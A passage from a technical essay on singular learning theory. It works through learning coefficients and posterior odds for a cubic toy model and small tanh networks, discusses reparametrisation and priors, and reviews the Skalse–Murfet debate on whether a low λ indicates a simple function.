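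Near −1, where w = −1 + u, the factor (w − 1)² is close to 4, so g ≈ 4u and K ≈ 8u². Near +1, where w = 1 + u, the factor w + 1 is close to 2, so g ≈ 2u² and K ≈ 2u⁴.

| | Near w = −1 | Near w = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | 8u² | 2u⁴ |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Length of the interval with K < 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.53 |
| Length of the interval with K < 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.17 |

With the average loss in place of the sampled loss, the unnormalised masses are

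near −1: ∫ (1/4)·exp(−8n·u²) du = (1/4)·√(π/(8n)) ≈ 0.157 · n^(−1/2)

near +1: ∫ (1/4)·exp(−2n·u⁴) du = (1/2)·Γ(5/4)·(2n)^(−1/4) ≈ 0.381 · n^(−1/4)

Dividing the two masses gives odds of about 2.43 · n^(1/4) in favour of the region near +1. That is 7.7 to 1 at n = 100, 24 to 1 at n = 10,000 and 77 to 1 at n = 1,000,000. The approximation is already good at n = 100, where the exact K gives 7.8 if the range is split at the hump between the two solutions. The odds grow slowly, since a tenfold increase takes 10,000 times as much data.

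In an actual sample, noise makes the average of the n observed outputs differ from 0 by about 1/√n. At n = 10,000, the odds are 24 to 1 if this average is exactly 0, 29 to 1 if it is one standard error above 0, and 10 to 1 if it is one standard error below. A negative average counts against the region near +1 because g is never negative there. This variation in the odds is part of the O_p(1) term and changes the factor in front of n^(1/4) but not the exponent.

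### Why the odds change although the data cannot separate −1 from +1

The parameters w = −1 and w = +1 compute the same function and have equal prior densities, so their posterior densities are equal after every dataset, as shown in the previous section. But the posterior odds between the regions around them grow without limit as data accumulates.

To see how both can be true, sort the parameters by the mean t = g(w) that they produce. In this model, the means play the part of functions. For a small positive t, one parameter near −1 has that mean, and two parameters near +1 have it, one on each side. Near −1 we have t ≈ 4u, so a small range of means of width dt comes from an interval of weights of length dt/4. Near +1 we have t ≈ 2u², and the two intervals together have length dt/√(2t). The prior density of w is the same in both places, so within the equivalence set for t the odds in favour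 of the region near +1 are

(1/√(2t)) / (1/4) = 4/√(2t) ≈ 2.83/√t

The prior and the parameter-function map set these odds for each value of t, and no dataset changes them, as proved earlier. But the odds differ between values of t, and data change how probable each value is. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on means within about 1/√n of zero, where the odds are higher.

| n | Typical size of t | Fixed odds at that t | Overall odds |
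|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 28 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 89 | 77 |

The two columns of odds differ because the overall figure averages over many values of t, including negative ones, which only the region near −1 can produce.

The data are evidence that the mean is close to 0, not that +1 is more likely than −1 to be the way a mean of 0 was produced. The prior already gave most of the probability of small positive means to the region near +1. In the Boolean network, the odds stayed at 3 to 1 because the two regions contained no nearly correct functions with different odds.

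The functional view can explain much of this. If U is the whole parameter space, V(ε) is the prior probability of all functions with excess loss below ε, so the induced prior on functions determines it. Lin shows that the λ for the whole space is the smallest of the local values, here 1/4. We can find that number from the prior density of t alone, because the density grows as 1/√t just above zero. But we can't find out from the density that the growth comes from weights near +1, because another model could have the same density with the growth divided equally between two regions. So the parametric view is right that λ belongs to a place in parameter space.

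### What the asymptotic formula leaves out

The formula describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and the terms it omits can determine the outcome even when n is large but finite. Murfet and Troiani expect some of these terms to matter for computer programs in particular, and they call the emphasis on λ a starting point.

One omission is the constant factor, which includes the prior. In the cubic model, suppose the prior density near +1 were one twenty-fifth of the density near −1. The odds for +1 would then be about 0.097 · n^(1/4), and the region near −1 would hold more posterior mass until n reached about 11,000. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise notes that the prior affects only the constant-order terms but can matter significantly at low n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how the posterior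 can then move to a region with the same loss and a lower λ once n is large enough to outweigh the constants.

The mass also depends on the size of the region. For the cubic model, we assumed that each region was wide enough to contain nearly all the mass around its solution. If we count only weights within 0.1 of each solution, the odds at n = 100 are 3.2 to 1, not 7.7 to 1, because much of the mass near +1 lies further out. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that anyone who uses a local λ has to choose such a radius. The limiting exponent doesn't depend on the radius if the region is small enough, but the mass at a given n does.

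*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself, rather than relying on the exponent, to compare unrelated neighbourhoods, such as those of networks that generalise well and badly. Volume seems the better quantity when n is fixed, because two regions with the same λ can have very different volumes, and at moderate n a region with a higher λ can have the larger volume.

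Even the exponent λ can be misleading at finite n. If K = 0.001·u² + u⁴, the quadratic term is larger very close to zero, so λ = 1/2. But the two terms are equal when each is one millionth, so until n approaches a million, the mass falls roughly as n^(−1/4), as if λ were 1/4. For this sort of reason, *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) separates the limiting λ from the values that sampling methods measure at a finite scale.

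A region whose best parameter is slightly wrong can hold more posterior mass than a region with an exact solution until n gets large, if its λ is lower. Let δ be the excess loss of that best parameter. In log odds, the imperfect region loses n·δ on average and gains the difference in λ times log n. Since n grows faster than log n, the region with the exact solution eventually holds more mass. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts as data accumulate.

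To put numbers on it, suppose that in the cubic model the excess loss near +1 were 0.001 + 2u⁴, so that only −1 was exactly right. The odds for the region near +1 would become roughly

2.43 · n^(1/4) · exp(−0.001·n)

These odds are 7 to 1 at n = 100 and 5 to 1 at n = 1,000. They are even at about n = 2,900, and by n = 10,000 they are around 900 to 1 against. In a particular dataset the crossover could come much earlier or later, because chance also affects which region fits the sample better. Murfet and Troiani make the same point about programs. A program that gives some wrong answers can have more posterior mass around it than a correct one when n is small or moderate.

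## One function, two arrangements of units: a small network worked through

The method that gave λ for the cubic model also works for the two-unit tanh network, where the parameters that compute f_0(x) = a0·tanh(b0·x) form twelve lines. Swapping the two units or flipping the signs of both of a unit's weights turns each line into one of three, so we only need λ on those three lines and at the points where they cross.

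With Gaussian noise, K(w) is proportional to the average of (f_w(x) − f_0(x))². We therefore expand f_w − f_0 in small changes to the weights and see which changes affect it at first order. We assume the inputs fill an interval.

### The silent unit

Start on the line where a2 = 0, and let b2 be any number except 0, b0 and −b0. Write a1 = a0 + p and b1 = b0 + q. To first order in p, q and a2,

f_w − f_0 ≈ p·tanh(b0·x) + q·a0·x·tanh′(b0·x) + a2·tanh(b2·x)

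K is then quadratic in p, q and a2, and it rises in every direction unless some combination of these three functions of x is zero everywhere. The earlier argument with complex values of x shows that the function containing b2 can't cancel the two that contain b0. Those two can't cancel each other either, because near the point where both are infinite, tanh grows like one over the distance and tanh′ like one over the distance squared.

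So K rises quadratically in three directions. The fourth weight, b2, has no effect while the unit is silent. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = 3/2, with m = 1.

On the line where b2 = 0 and a2 is not zero, the last term becomes a2·b2·x. Since x is finite everywhere, this term can't cancel the other two. The data now constrain b2 instead of a2, and again λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

### The duplicated unit

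On the third line, both units have incoming weight b0 and their outgoing weights add up to a0. Write b1 = b0 + u1 and b2 = b0 + u2. Expanding both units around b0 gives

f_w − f_0 ≈ P·tanh(b0·x) + Q·x·tanh′(b0·x) + R·x²·tanh″(b0·x)

with

P = a1 + a2 − a0

Q = a1·u1 + a2·u2

R = (a1·u1² + a2·u2²)/2

Let v = b1 − b2 be the difference between the incoming weights. Then R can be rewritten as

R = (Q² + a1·a2·v²) / (2·(a1 + a2))

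P and Q affect the function at first order, but v appears only as v². The three functions of x can't cancel, because near the point where they are infinite they grow at three different rates. We can use P, Q, v and a2 as coordinates in place of the four weights, since the determinant of the change is a1 + a2 up to sign, which is not zero here. If both outgoing weights are nonzero, K therefore stays within constant factors of

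P² + Q² + v⁴

The fourth coordinate, a2, only sets how the two units split the output, and K does not depend on it along the line. So λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4, with m = 1. Amari and colleagues use similar coordinates, a centre and a difference, for a mixture of two Gaussian bumps, where the difference also first appears as a square.

For example, suppose a0 = b0 = 1, a1 = a2 = 1/2 and x = 1. Raising both incoming weights from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.039. Moving them apart, to 1.1 and 0.9, changes it by only 0.0032, because one unit's increase nearly cancels the other's decrease. Moving them twice as far apart, to 1.2 and 0.8, changes it by 0.0127, about four times as much. The squared error is therefore about 16 times as large, as expected for a fourth-order term.

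### Where the lines cross

Near a2 = b2 = 0, the second unit contributes about a2·b2·x, so K behaves like p² + q² + (a2·b2)². The term (a2·b2)² is the cross from the previous section, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Adding p² and q² raises λ to 3/2 and leaves m at 2.

The silent line also meets the duplicated line, at a2 = 0 and b2 = b0. Near that point, K behaves like P² + Q² + a2²·v⁴. The last term has λ = 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 (from a2²) and 1/4 (from v⁴). P² and Q² contribute 1/2 each, so the total is 5/4.

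| Second unit | K behaves like | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 = 0, b2 not 0 or ±b0 | p² + q² + a2² | 3/2 | 1 |
| b2 = 0, a2 not 0 | p² + q² + b2² | 3/2 | 1 |
| a2 = 0 and b2 = 0 | p² + q² + (a2·b2)² | 3/2 | 2 |
| b2 = b1 = b0, both outgoing weights nonzero | P² + Q² + v⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| b2 = b1 = b0, a2 = 0 | P² + Q² + a2²·v⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |

### Which arrangement the posterior favours

The values of λ differ by 1/4, so the odds in favour of the duplicated arrangement grow as n^(1/4). At n = 10,000 this factor is 10, before multiplying by constants.

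To estimate the constants, suppose a0 = b0 = 1, the inputs are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the noise variance is 1, and the prior density is the same in both places. We can then compare the parameters near the duplicated line with a2 between 0.45 and 0.55 to those near the silent line with b2 between 4.95 and 5.05. Integrating the leading terms of K gives odds of about 1.1·n^(1/4) in favor of the duplicated arrangement, or roughly 11 to 1 at n = 10,000 and 36 to 1 at n = 1,000,000.

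The advantage is smaller against the corner where a2 and b2 are both zero. The corner's multiplicity of 2 gives it an extra factor of log n, which is 9.2 at n = 10,000 and nearly cancels the factor of 10. At a million examples the ratio n^(1/4)/log n is still only 2.3, so constant factors could easily determine which of the two regions has more posterior mass.

With enough data, though, this network's posterior favours arrangements in which both units contribute to the function over those in which one is idle. A low λ therefore does not necessarily mean that few units are active.

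### Checking against published values

Few networks have a known exact λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters and notes that general neural networks may need new techniques. One-input tanh networks are among the few with a known λ. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, groups the hidden units by incoming weight, ignoring signs, and proves that λ is the sum of the groups' contributions. For two units and a true function that needs only one, Aoyagi's formula gives 5/4 if the units have the same incoming weight and 3/2 if they don't, which matches the table.

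Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a bound that covers any number of spare units and matches the known exact values for one-input tanh networks. For the two-unit network, the bound gives 3/2 with multiplicity 2 at the corner and 5/4 with multiplicity 1 where the silent and duplicated lines cross.

Kurumadani explains the bound with a shopping analogy. In a one-input, one-output network, each spare unit provides one coin, for its one incoming weight. The coins buy independent functions of x that the spare units can add to the output, and each function's price is the power of the incoming weights at which it first appears. The shopper buys the cheapest functions first and can buy a fraction of one. Each function bought adds 1/2 to λ.

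Spare units with weights near zero can add x, x³, x⁵ and so on, because tanh is an odd function. These terms appear at orders 1, 3, 5, 7, … in a unit's incoming weight. If the spare units instead copy a working unit, their first-order effect is one that the working unit can already produce by changing its own incoming weight, so new terms appear at orders 2, 3, 4, 5, … in the difference between the two incoming weights. With one spare unit, only the lowest order matters, and dividing 1/2 by that order gives the 1/2 and 1/4 found above.

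With more spare units, this advantage disappears. Nine spare units are exactly enough for three items from either list, since 1 + 3 + 5 and 2 + 3 + 4 both equal 9. From ten spare units on, the network with idle units has the lower λ.

### More than one input

The comparison also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose each of the two units has N inputs, so that b1 and b2 are lists of N weights. A silent second unit still adds only 1/2 to λ, because the data constrain its one outgoing weight and leave its N incoming weights free. In the duplicated network, the difference v has N components, and K rises with the fourth power of each, which adds N/4 to λ.

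The total for the duplicated network also follows from a formula in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024). If K rises quadratically in r of d directions and with the fourth power in the rest, then λ = (d + r)/4. Here r = N + 1 and d = 2N + 1, which excludes the free split between the outgoing weights.

| Inputs per unit | λ, silent unit | λ, duplicated unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
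| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5/2 | 11/4 |

So the comparison favours sharing the work between units only when they have one input and no bias. With two inputs the arrangements tie, and with three or more the comparison favours leaving a unit idle. A bias has the same effect as an additional input, so one input and a bias also give a tie. Units in practical networks usually have many inputs, and for those the comparison favours leaving a unit idle.

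Experiments on small networks also suggest that the posterior favours idle units. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) studies a network whose hidden units each have one input and a bias, and gives the data increasing weight in the posterior. As it does so, redundant units collapse and the effective number of active units falls. Activity is measured from the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so two equal copies count as two active units. For one spare tanh unit of this kind, the two arrangements have the same λ, so λ alone would not explain the collapse. The prior may have contributed.

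Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, summarises a 2021 thesis that sampled the posteriors of small ReLU networks while varying the true function. When one unit was enough to compute that function, nearly all the posterior mass was on networks with one unit switched off. This result does not test the tanh values, because a ReLU unit with a bias can return zero for every input in a bounded range, and small changes to its weights then have no effect. Such a unit adds nothing to λ, and a duplicate unit cannot add less.

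### Three kinds of equivalence

We can now group the ways two parameters can compute the same function according to their effect on the posterior, and ask whether any of them amounts to a different internal algorithm.

A network with one hidden layer of H tanh units has H!·2^H combinations of unit swaps and sign flips, or 8 for two units. Each combination maps any neighbourhood in parameter space to one with the same volume and the same functions. The regions around two parameters related in this way therefore have the same λ, m and constant factor, and under the usual symmetric priors they have equal posterior mass on every dataset. Nobody would call this a change of algorithm, since it only relabels units or flips the sign of a signal that the next weight flips back.

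When a network has no redundant units, these swapped copies are separate points. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding one unit to each layer joins them all into one connected set. Parameters in the same connected set can still have different geometry. In the two-unit tanh network, for example, λ drops from 3/2 to 5/4 where the silent line meets the duplicated line.

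**Continuous rescalings.** If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number, the function stays the same. Every parameter with a working unit therefore lies on a curve of equivalent parameters. Daniel Murfet, interviewed in episode 31 of AXRP (2024), calls these rescalings "boring generic symmetries". They make every ReLU network singular, but λ is constant along each curve because the rescaling maps the neighbourhood of one parameter smoothly onto that of another. As the amount of data grows, the posterior therefore doesn't increasingly favour any part of the curve. The prior determines how the mass is spread along it, as it did for the hyperbola a·b = 1.

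Rescaling a single unit is like measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres, so it is hard to see as a new algorithm. The case is less clear for the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, because there the invertible matrix mixes the hidden units with one another. This mixing leaves λ unchanged, although someone who studied the individual units would describe the two networks very differently.

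Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick find in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that some ReLU networks have hidden symmetries besides swaps and rescalings, while others have only those two kinds.

**Rearrangements that change the geometry.** The silent-unit and duplicated networks are an example. No symmetry of the whole parameter space turns one into the other, and the difference in λ gives one region an advantage that grows with the amount of data. *Patterning* describes λ as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among solutions with equal loss. The word "algorithm" fits the tanh example only loosely, since both networks produce their output by scaling the same tanh curve, and the duplicated network just does so in two parts.

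λ also does not sort these networks the way an engineer would. Outgoing weights of 1/2 and 1/2 give the same λ as weights of 3 and −2, which also add up to 1. In the second case one unit works against the other, and deleting the first would leave an output of −2·tanh(x). On the other hand, two networks with an idle second unit have different values of λ if its incoming weight is 5 in one and 1 in the other, even though the next layer ignores that unit in both.

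Some rearrangements do not change λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* describes a network with eight weights in which three families of parameters compute the same function. No symmetry of the network turns one family into another, yet λ = 4 in all three, the value for a regular model with eight weights. Equal values of λ therefore don't show that two networks work in the same way. Different values can come from an unused weight, as in the tanh network with an idle unit.

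## What depends on the choice of coordinates, prior and notion of simplicity

We have described a network by its weights, but we could instead use other numbers, such as the logarithm or cube root of each weight, and the network would still compute the same functions. If the posterior then favoured a different arrangement of units, the difference would be an artefact of notation. Some quantities, including the posterior density, do change with the description.

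### Density and mass

Let v = R(w) be a new coordinate for a single weight w, where R is invertible. An interval of w of width dw becomes an interval of v of width |R′(w)|·dw. Both intervals contain the same parameters and so have the same probability, which means that the density has to change:

density of v = density of w / |R′(w)|

With several weights, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces R′(w). The density falls where R stretches the space and rises where R compresses it, so its peak can move to a different setting of the weights, but the probability mass of a region stays the same.

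This matters for ordinary training because training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) searches for the parameter with the highest posterior density under a Gaussian prior. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues use a model that adds two bell-shaped curves with heights exp(θL) and exp(θR), where each θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data, the density of θR peaks at 0, where the height is 1, but the density of the height itself peaks at exp(−1.2²), or about 0.24. The probability that the height is below 1 is 1/2 in either coordinate. When Qiu and colleagues fitted the model to data, maximizing the posterior density of the θs gave a clearly different curve from maximizing the posterior density of the heights.

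They also show that replacing θ with (θ − θ0)³ makes the density infinite at θ0, so a search for the most probable parameter returns θ0 whatever the data are. Replacing θ with 1/θ has a milder effect. A standard Gaussian prior on θ peaks at θ = 0, but the density of 1/θ peaks where θ is √2 or −√2. When Qiu and colleagues fitted a linear model in this form, the preference for small coefficients disappeared and the fitted curve was less smooth.

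Searching for the most probable function avoids the dependence on how we write the weights, but defining a density over functions requires choosing how to measure the distance between them. Qiu and colleagues use the average squared difference over a chosen distribution of inputs. In a synthetic regression task where the prior and noise level matched those used to generate the data, the most probable function had a lower test error than the most probable parameter. That advantage depended on comparing functions over the whole range of test inputs, from −1 to 1. Comparing them only between −0.1 and 0.1 made the result worse.

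Another problem, which Wolpert had noticed, is that the density over functions is infinite at networks with duplicated units. Maximising the density would therefore select such a network whatever the data, so Qiu and colleagues use an approximation that removes the infinities. It penalises networks whose outputs change a lot when their weights change at random. This gave lower errors than standard training on seven of eight small regression datasets, but hardly improved accuracy on images. For a large network first trained on other photographs, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4%, and calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 2.6% to 2.1%.

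These problems all concern the density at a single point. An average over the posterior is the same in any coordinates, and so are the odds between two regions, as long as we convert the prior and the regions' boundaries to the new coordinates. In the cubic model, the odds at n = 10,000 would still be 24 to 1. We have to convert the boundaries because a ball around a parameter usually becomes some other shape in the new coordinates.

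### Smooth changes of coordinates

The exponent λ is more robust than the mass. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, even if we measure volume afresh in the new coordinates instead of carrying the prior over. Close to a given parameter, such a change multiplies every small volume by a factor between two positive constants, c1 and c2. If nearly correct parameters have volume V(ε) in the old coordinates, they have a volume between c1·V(ε) and c2·V(ε) in the new ones. This can change the constant in the volume law but not λ or m.

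Curvature, the usual measure of how flat a minimum is, does depend on the coordinates. Take the network f(x) = w1·ReLU(w2·x) and let the true function be ReLU(x). For positive weights, K is proportional to (w1·w2 − 1)². The network computes the same function at w1 = w2 = 1 as at w1 = 10, w2 = 0.1, and λ is 1/2 at both points, but the sum of the two second derivatives of this expression is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second.

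In 2017 Dinh and colleagues used rescalings like this one to argue against explaining generalisation by flatness. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) partly defends flatness by showing that it also stays consistent if the rule for measuring distances is transformed along with the coordinates. λ requires no such rule. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tests whether numerical estimates of λ also stay constant when the weights of ReLU networks are rescaled over eight orders of magnitude. They did, up to statistical error, when the sampler's step sizes were suitably adjusted.

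### A different prior in the new coordinates

The smooth inverse is essential. Let the excess loss be K = w², with a uniform prior on w between −1 and 1, and write w = v³. Each v still gives exactly one w. But the derivative of v³ is 3v², which is zero at v = 0, so there is no positive constant c1 and Lau and colleagues' proof does not apply.

In the new coordinate v, K = v⁶, and λ depends on whether we carry the old prior over or choose a new one. If we carry it over, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* does by absorbing the change of volume into the prior, v has density 3v²/2. If we choose a new uniform prior on v, the density is 1/2.

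| | Uniform prior on w, carried over to v | New uniform prior on v |
|---|---|---|
| Density of v | 3v²/2 | 1/2 |
| Prior probability that K < ε | ε^(1/2) | ε^(1/6) |
| The same at ε = 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/6 |

With k = 3, the formula (h + 1)/(2k) gives the same values, 1/2 for h = 2 and 1/6 for h = 0. The uniform prior on v is equivalent to a density of |w|^(−2/3)/6 on w, which is infinite at w = 0. Adopting it therefore means holding a different belief about w, which causes the drop from 1/2 to 1/6.

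A new prior can also reverse which value of w the posterior favours. If we write w = v³ − 1 in the cubic model and put a uniform prior on v, λ near w = −1 falls from 1/2 to 1/6, while λ near w = +1 stays at 1/4. The odds are then about 4.1·n^(1/12) in favour of −1. At n = 10,000 they are roughly 9 to 1 for −1, compared with 24 to 1 for +1 under the original prior.

The objection about coordinates is partly right, because researchers usually put a Gaussian prior on whatever parameters the architecture uses. Writing each weight as the cube of a new parameter leaves the family of functions unchanged, but a Gaussian prior on the new parameters gives a different posterior. Any claim that the posterior favours some internal algorithm is therefore a claim about a model together with its prior.

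The set of parameters that the prior allows matters even more than its density. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compares two ways to add numbers modulo p when the answer is noisy, so that a + b is the most probable output and all the others are equally probable. A lookup table stores a separate distribution over the p answers for each of the p² input pairs. A shared rule stores one distribution over the error and uses it for every pair. Each distribution has p − 1 free numbers, and K rises quadratically in each of them, so

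λ = p²·(p − 1)/2 for the lookup table, and λ = (p − 1)/2 for the shared rule.

For p = 5, λ is 50 for the lookup table and 2 for the shared rule, although their predictions are identical. Adding unused or duplicated parameters changes neither value. But the shared rule is also a lookup table in which all the entries agree. λ at that point is 50 under a prior that allows every table, and 2 only under a prior that rules out tables whose entries disagree.

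Lžičař also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this task. For p = 5, small changes to its weights could alter its predictions in 100 independent ways, as many as for the lookup table. The number was the same before training, when the weights were random, so it came from the freedom of the weights and gave no evidence of what the network had learned.

### Approximations that treat equal functions unequally

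Approximations to the posterior can depend on the choice of coordinates, even though the exact posterior doesn't. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the best parameter, whose width in each direction depends on the curvature there. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the Laplace approximation's poor results in large networks to distinct parameters that compute the same function.

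The linear unit f(x) = a·b·x from earlier shows how this happens. With standard Gaussian priors and a lot of data for a slope of 1, the exact posterior is densest near a = b = 1 (or the mirror image with both signs flipped). At that point the hyperbola a·b = 1 runs in the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount t. The data add no curvature in this direction, so the width of the Gaussian approximation there comes from the prior alone. But the Gaussian extends along a straight line, where the slope is (1 + t)·(1 − t) = 1 − t². The average of t² under the Gaussian is 1/2, so networks drawn from it have an average slope of 1/2 instead of 1, even with more data.

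Roy and colleagues compared three methods on images of digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes. The first method draws weights from the Gaussian and runs the network with them. The second uses the same weights in a linear approximation of the network, for which moving along the straight line really has no effect. The third, their own, takes many small random steps, recomputing the curvature at each one and moving only in directions that change the function.

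| Test accuracy | Gaussian, original network | Gaussian, linearised network | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The first method does about as well as guessing on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues got meaningful samples from it only with a much tighter prior. They also found that the problem shrinks when more data constrain more of the directions, as their explanation predicts.

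An exact posterior can give different densities to parameters that compute the same function. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior density at a = b = 1 is about three times the density at a = 2, b = 1/2 whatever the data, because the prior density is about three times as high. Their further claim that a true posterior should give each function a single density, whichever parameter computes it, is therefore too strong. The problem with the Gaussian approximation is that it gives a lot of probability to parameters that don't fit the data. This is a good reason to distrust Gaussian approximations of a network's posterior, but it doesn't affect the exact posterior.

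### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Neural networks often have enough weights to fit their training data in many ways, and most of the functions that fit would do badly on new data. Yet trained networks usually do well. Some writers have used singular learning theory to explain this, and in 2023 Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, criticised the explanation. As Skalse reconstructs it, the argument has three premises:

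1. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on regions with low λ.
2. A region with low λ has few effective parameters, so the function it computes is simple.
3. Simple functions tend to do well on new data.

Skalse accepts the first premise as a theorem and has no quarrel with the third, but argues that nothing in the mathematics supports the second. The counterexample is a polynomial with 15 weights:

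f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Most people would call the constant function 1 the simplest, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the weights that give x⁴ can move in more directions without changing the function. If the 14 weights other than θ1 are all zero, we can change any one of them and still have x⁴. The constant function has only 13 such directions.

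However, counting directions does not give λ, as the crossing lines in the tanh network showed. If the inputs fill an interval, K stays within constant factors of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own weights, so the coefficients' contributions to λ add up. A product of weights contributes 1/2 whether it has to equal 1 or 0, so λ = 5/2 for all five functions. (With only the single data point, λ = 1/2 for all five.) The multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the example still favours x⁴, but only by powers of a logarithm.

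The criticism still holds after this correction, as we can see from a smaller model, f(x) = a·x + b³. If the true function is x, the weight b has to be 0, where K rises as b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, K rises quadratically in both weights and λ = 1. If we cube a instead of b, the two values swap. Both models contain the same straight lines, so the parameter-function map alone determines which of the two functions has the lower λ.

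Skalse concludes that the theory guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior that the network and its weights imply. This guarantee reassures only someone who already believes that the prior suits the problems people want to solve. In Skalse's view, neural networks predict well because their parameter-function maps favour simple functions, as in the counts by Valle Pérez and colleagues, and because training finds functions roughly in proportion to their probability. Skalse argues that λ adds nothing to the explanation if one has to assume a favourable map anyway.

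### The replies

Daniel Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function in itself. Murfet wasn't sure which polynomial had the lower λ but agreed that somebody could build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ.

Murfet also separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more weights than it seems to need can predict well at all, and Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. Murfet granted that the theory is far from answering this, and that some introductory writing had given readers the opposite impression. But the theory does reduce the second question to why networks have a low λ on natural data.

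Skalse agreed that the reduction was not trivial and that the two of them had no technical disagreement. But Skalse had never found the first question very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give some probability to every computable model and the number of weights would hardly matter. On the second question, Skalse still expected to learn more by studying the parameter-function map directly.

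Liam Carroll, who had written one of the introductions, suspected that the polynomial was a pathological case and that λ and simplicity go together in practice. As evidence, Carroll cited a small network whose posterior preferred one active unit to two. Skalse accepted both points and thought a low λ "almost certainly" goes with simplicity in neural networks, but answered that this is a further assumption about networks and does not follow from the theorems. The tanh network with one input is a reason for caution, because its λ is lower when both units are active.

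Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected to the claim that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together, so a complicated map gives complicated values of λ, as in Skalse's own example. Forré also cited Watanabe's result that the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n for large n.

For Skalse's polynomial, this formula gives an error of 2.5/n. A regular model with 15 parameters would have an error of 7.5/n, and one with only the five coefficients would have 2.5/n. The ten extra weights therefore don't increase the error at this order, which is a good answer to Murfet's first question. The formula doesn't help with the second, because the error is 2.5/n whether the true function is the constant or x⁴. It also applies only when there is plenty of data, and Skalse's complaint is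 about small datasets. With unlimited data, older results in learning theory already guarantee good predictions for a wide class of learners.

Forré and Skalse can both be right about the map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any map, so they cannot explain what is special about the maps of neural networks. But the value of λ for a given network must be calculated from that network's map.

### λ and Kolmogorov complexity

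One precise measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Changing the universal machine that runs the program changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that any computable way of describing objects gives an upper bound on it, up to a constant, but that the bound can be arbitrarily loose.

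λ differs from Kolmogorov complexity in several ways. Kolmogorov complexity is a number of bits, whereas λ is a rate, the number of extra bits needed each time we halve a small error. λ also depends on which inputs the data come from. Most importantly for comparing internal algorithms, a function has one Kolmogorov complexity but can have several values of λ. In the tanh network, the parameters that compute tanh(x) have λ = 3/2 if one unit is silent and 5/4 if both units are duplicates.

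Troiani and Murfet (2026) show in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the two notions are still related. They use the Solomonoff distribution M. If a universal computer reads random bits as its program, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, then M(z) is the probability that its output begins with the string z. A given program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ), so M gives a high probability to strings with short programs. One can treat −log M(z) as the length of a code for z in natural-log units.

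Some of the programs that contribute to M are samplers, which use their remaining random bits to generate data from a statistical model. Troiani and Murfet build one for any computable Bayesian model that meets some conditions. It works as follows:

1. Start with a cube that contains the whole parameter space.
2. Before writing observation number t, divide the current cube into smaller cubes of half the width and pick one with probability proportional to its prior mass. Repeat until moving around inside the cube changes the log-probability of any observation by at most 1/t².
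3. Write an observation drawn from the model at the centre of the current cube, and go back to step 2.

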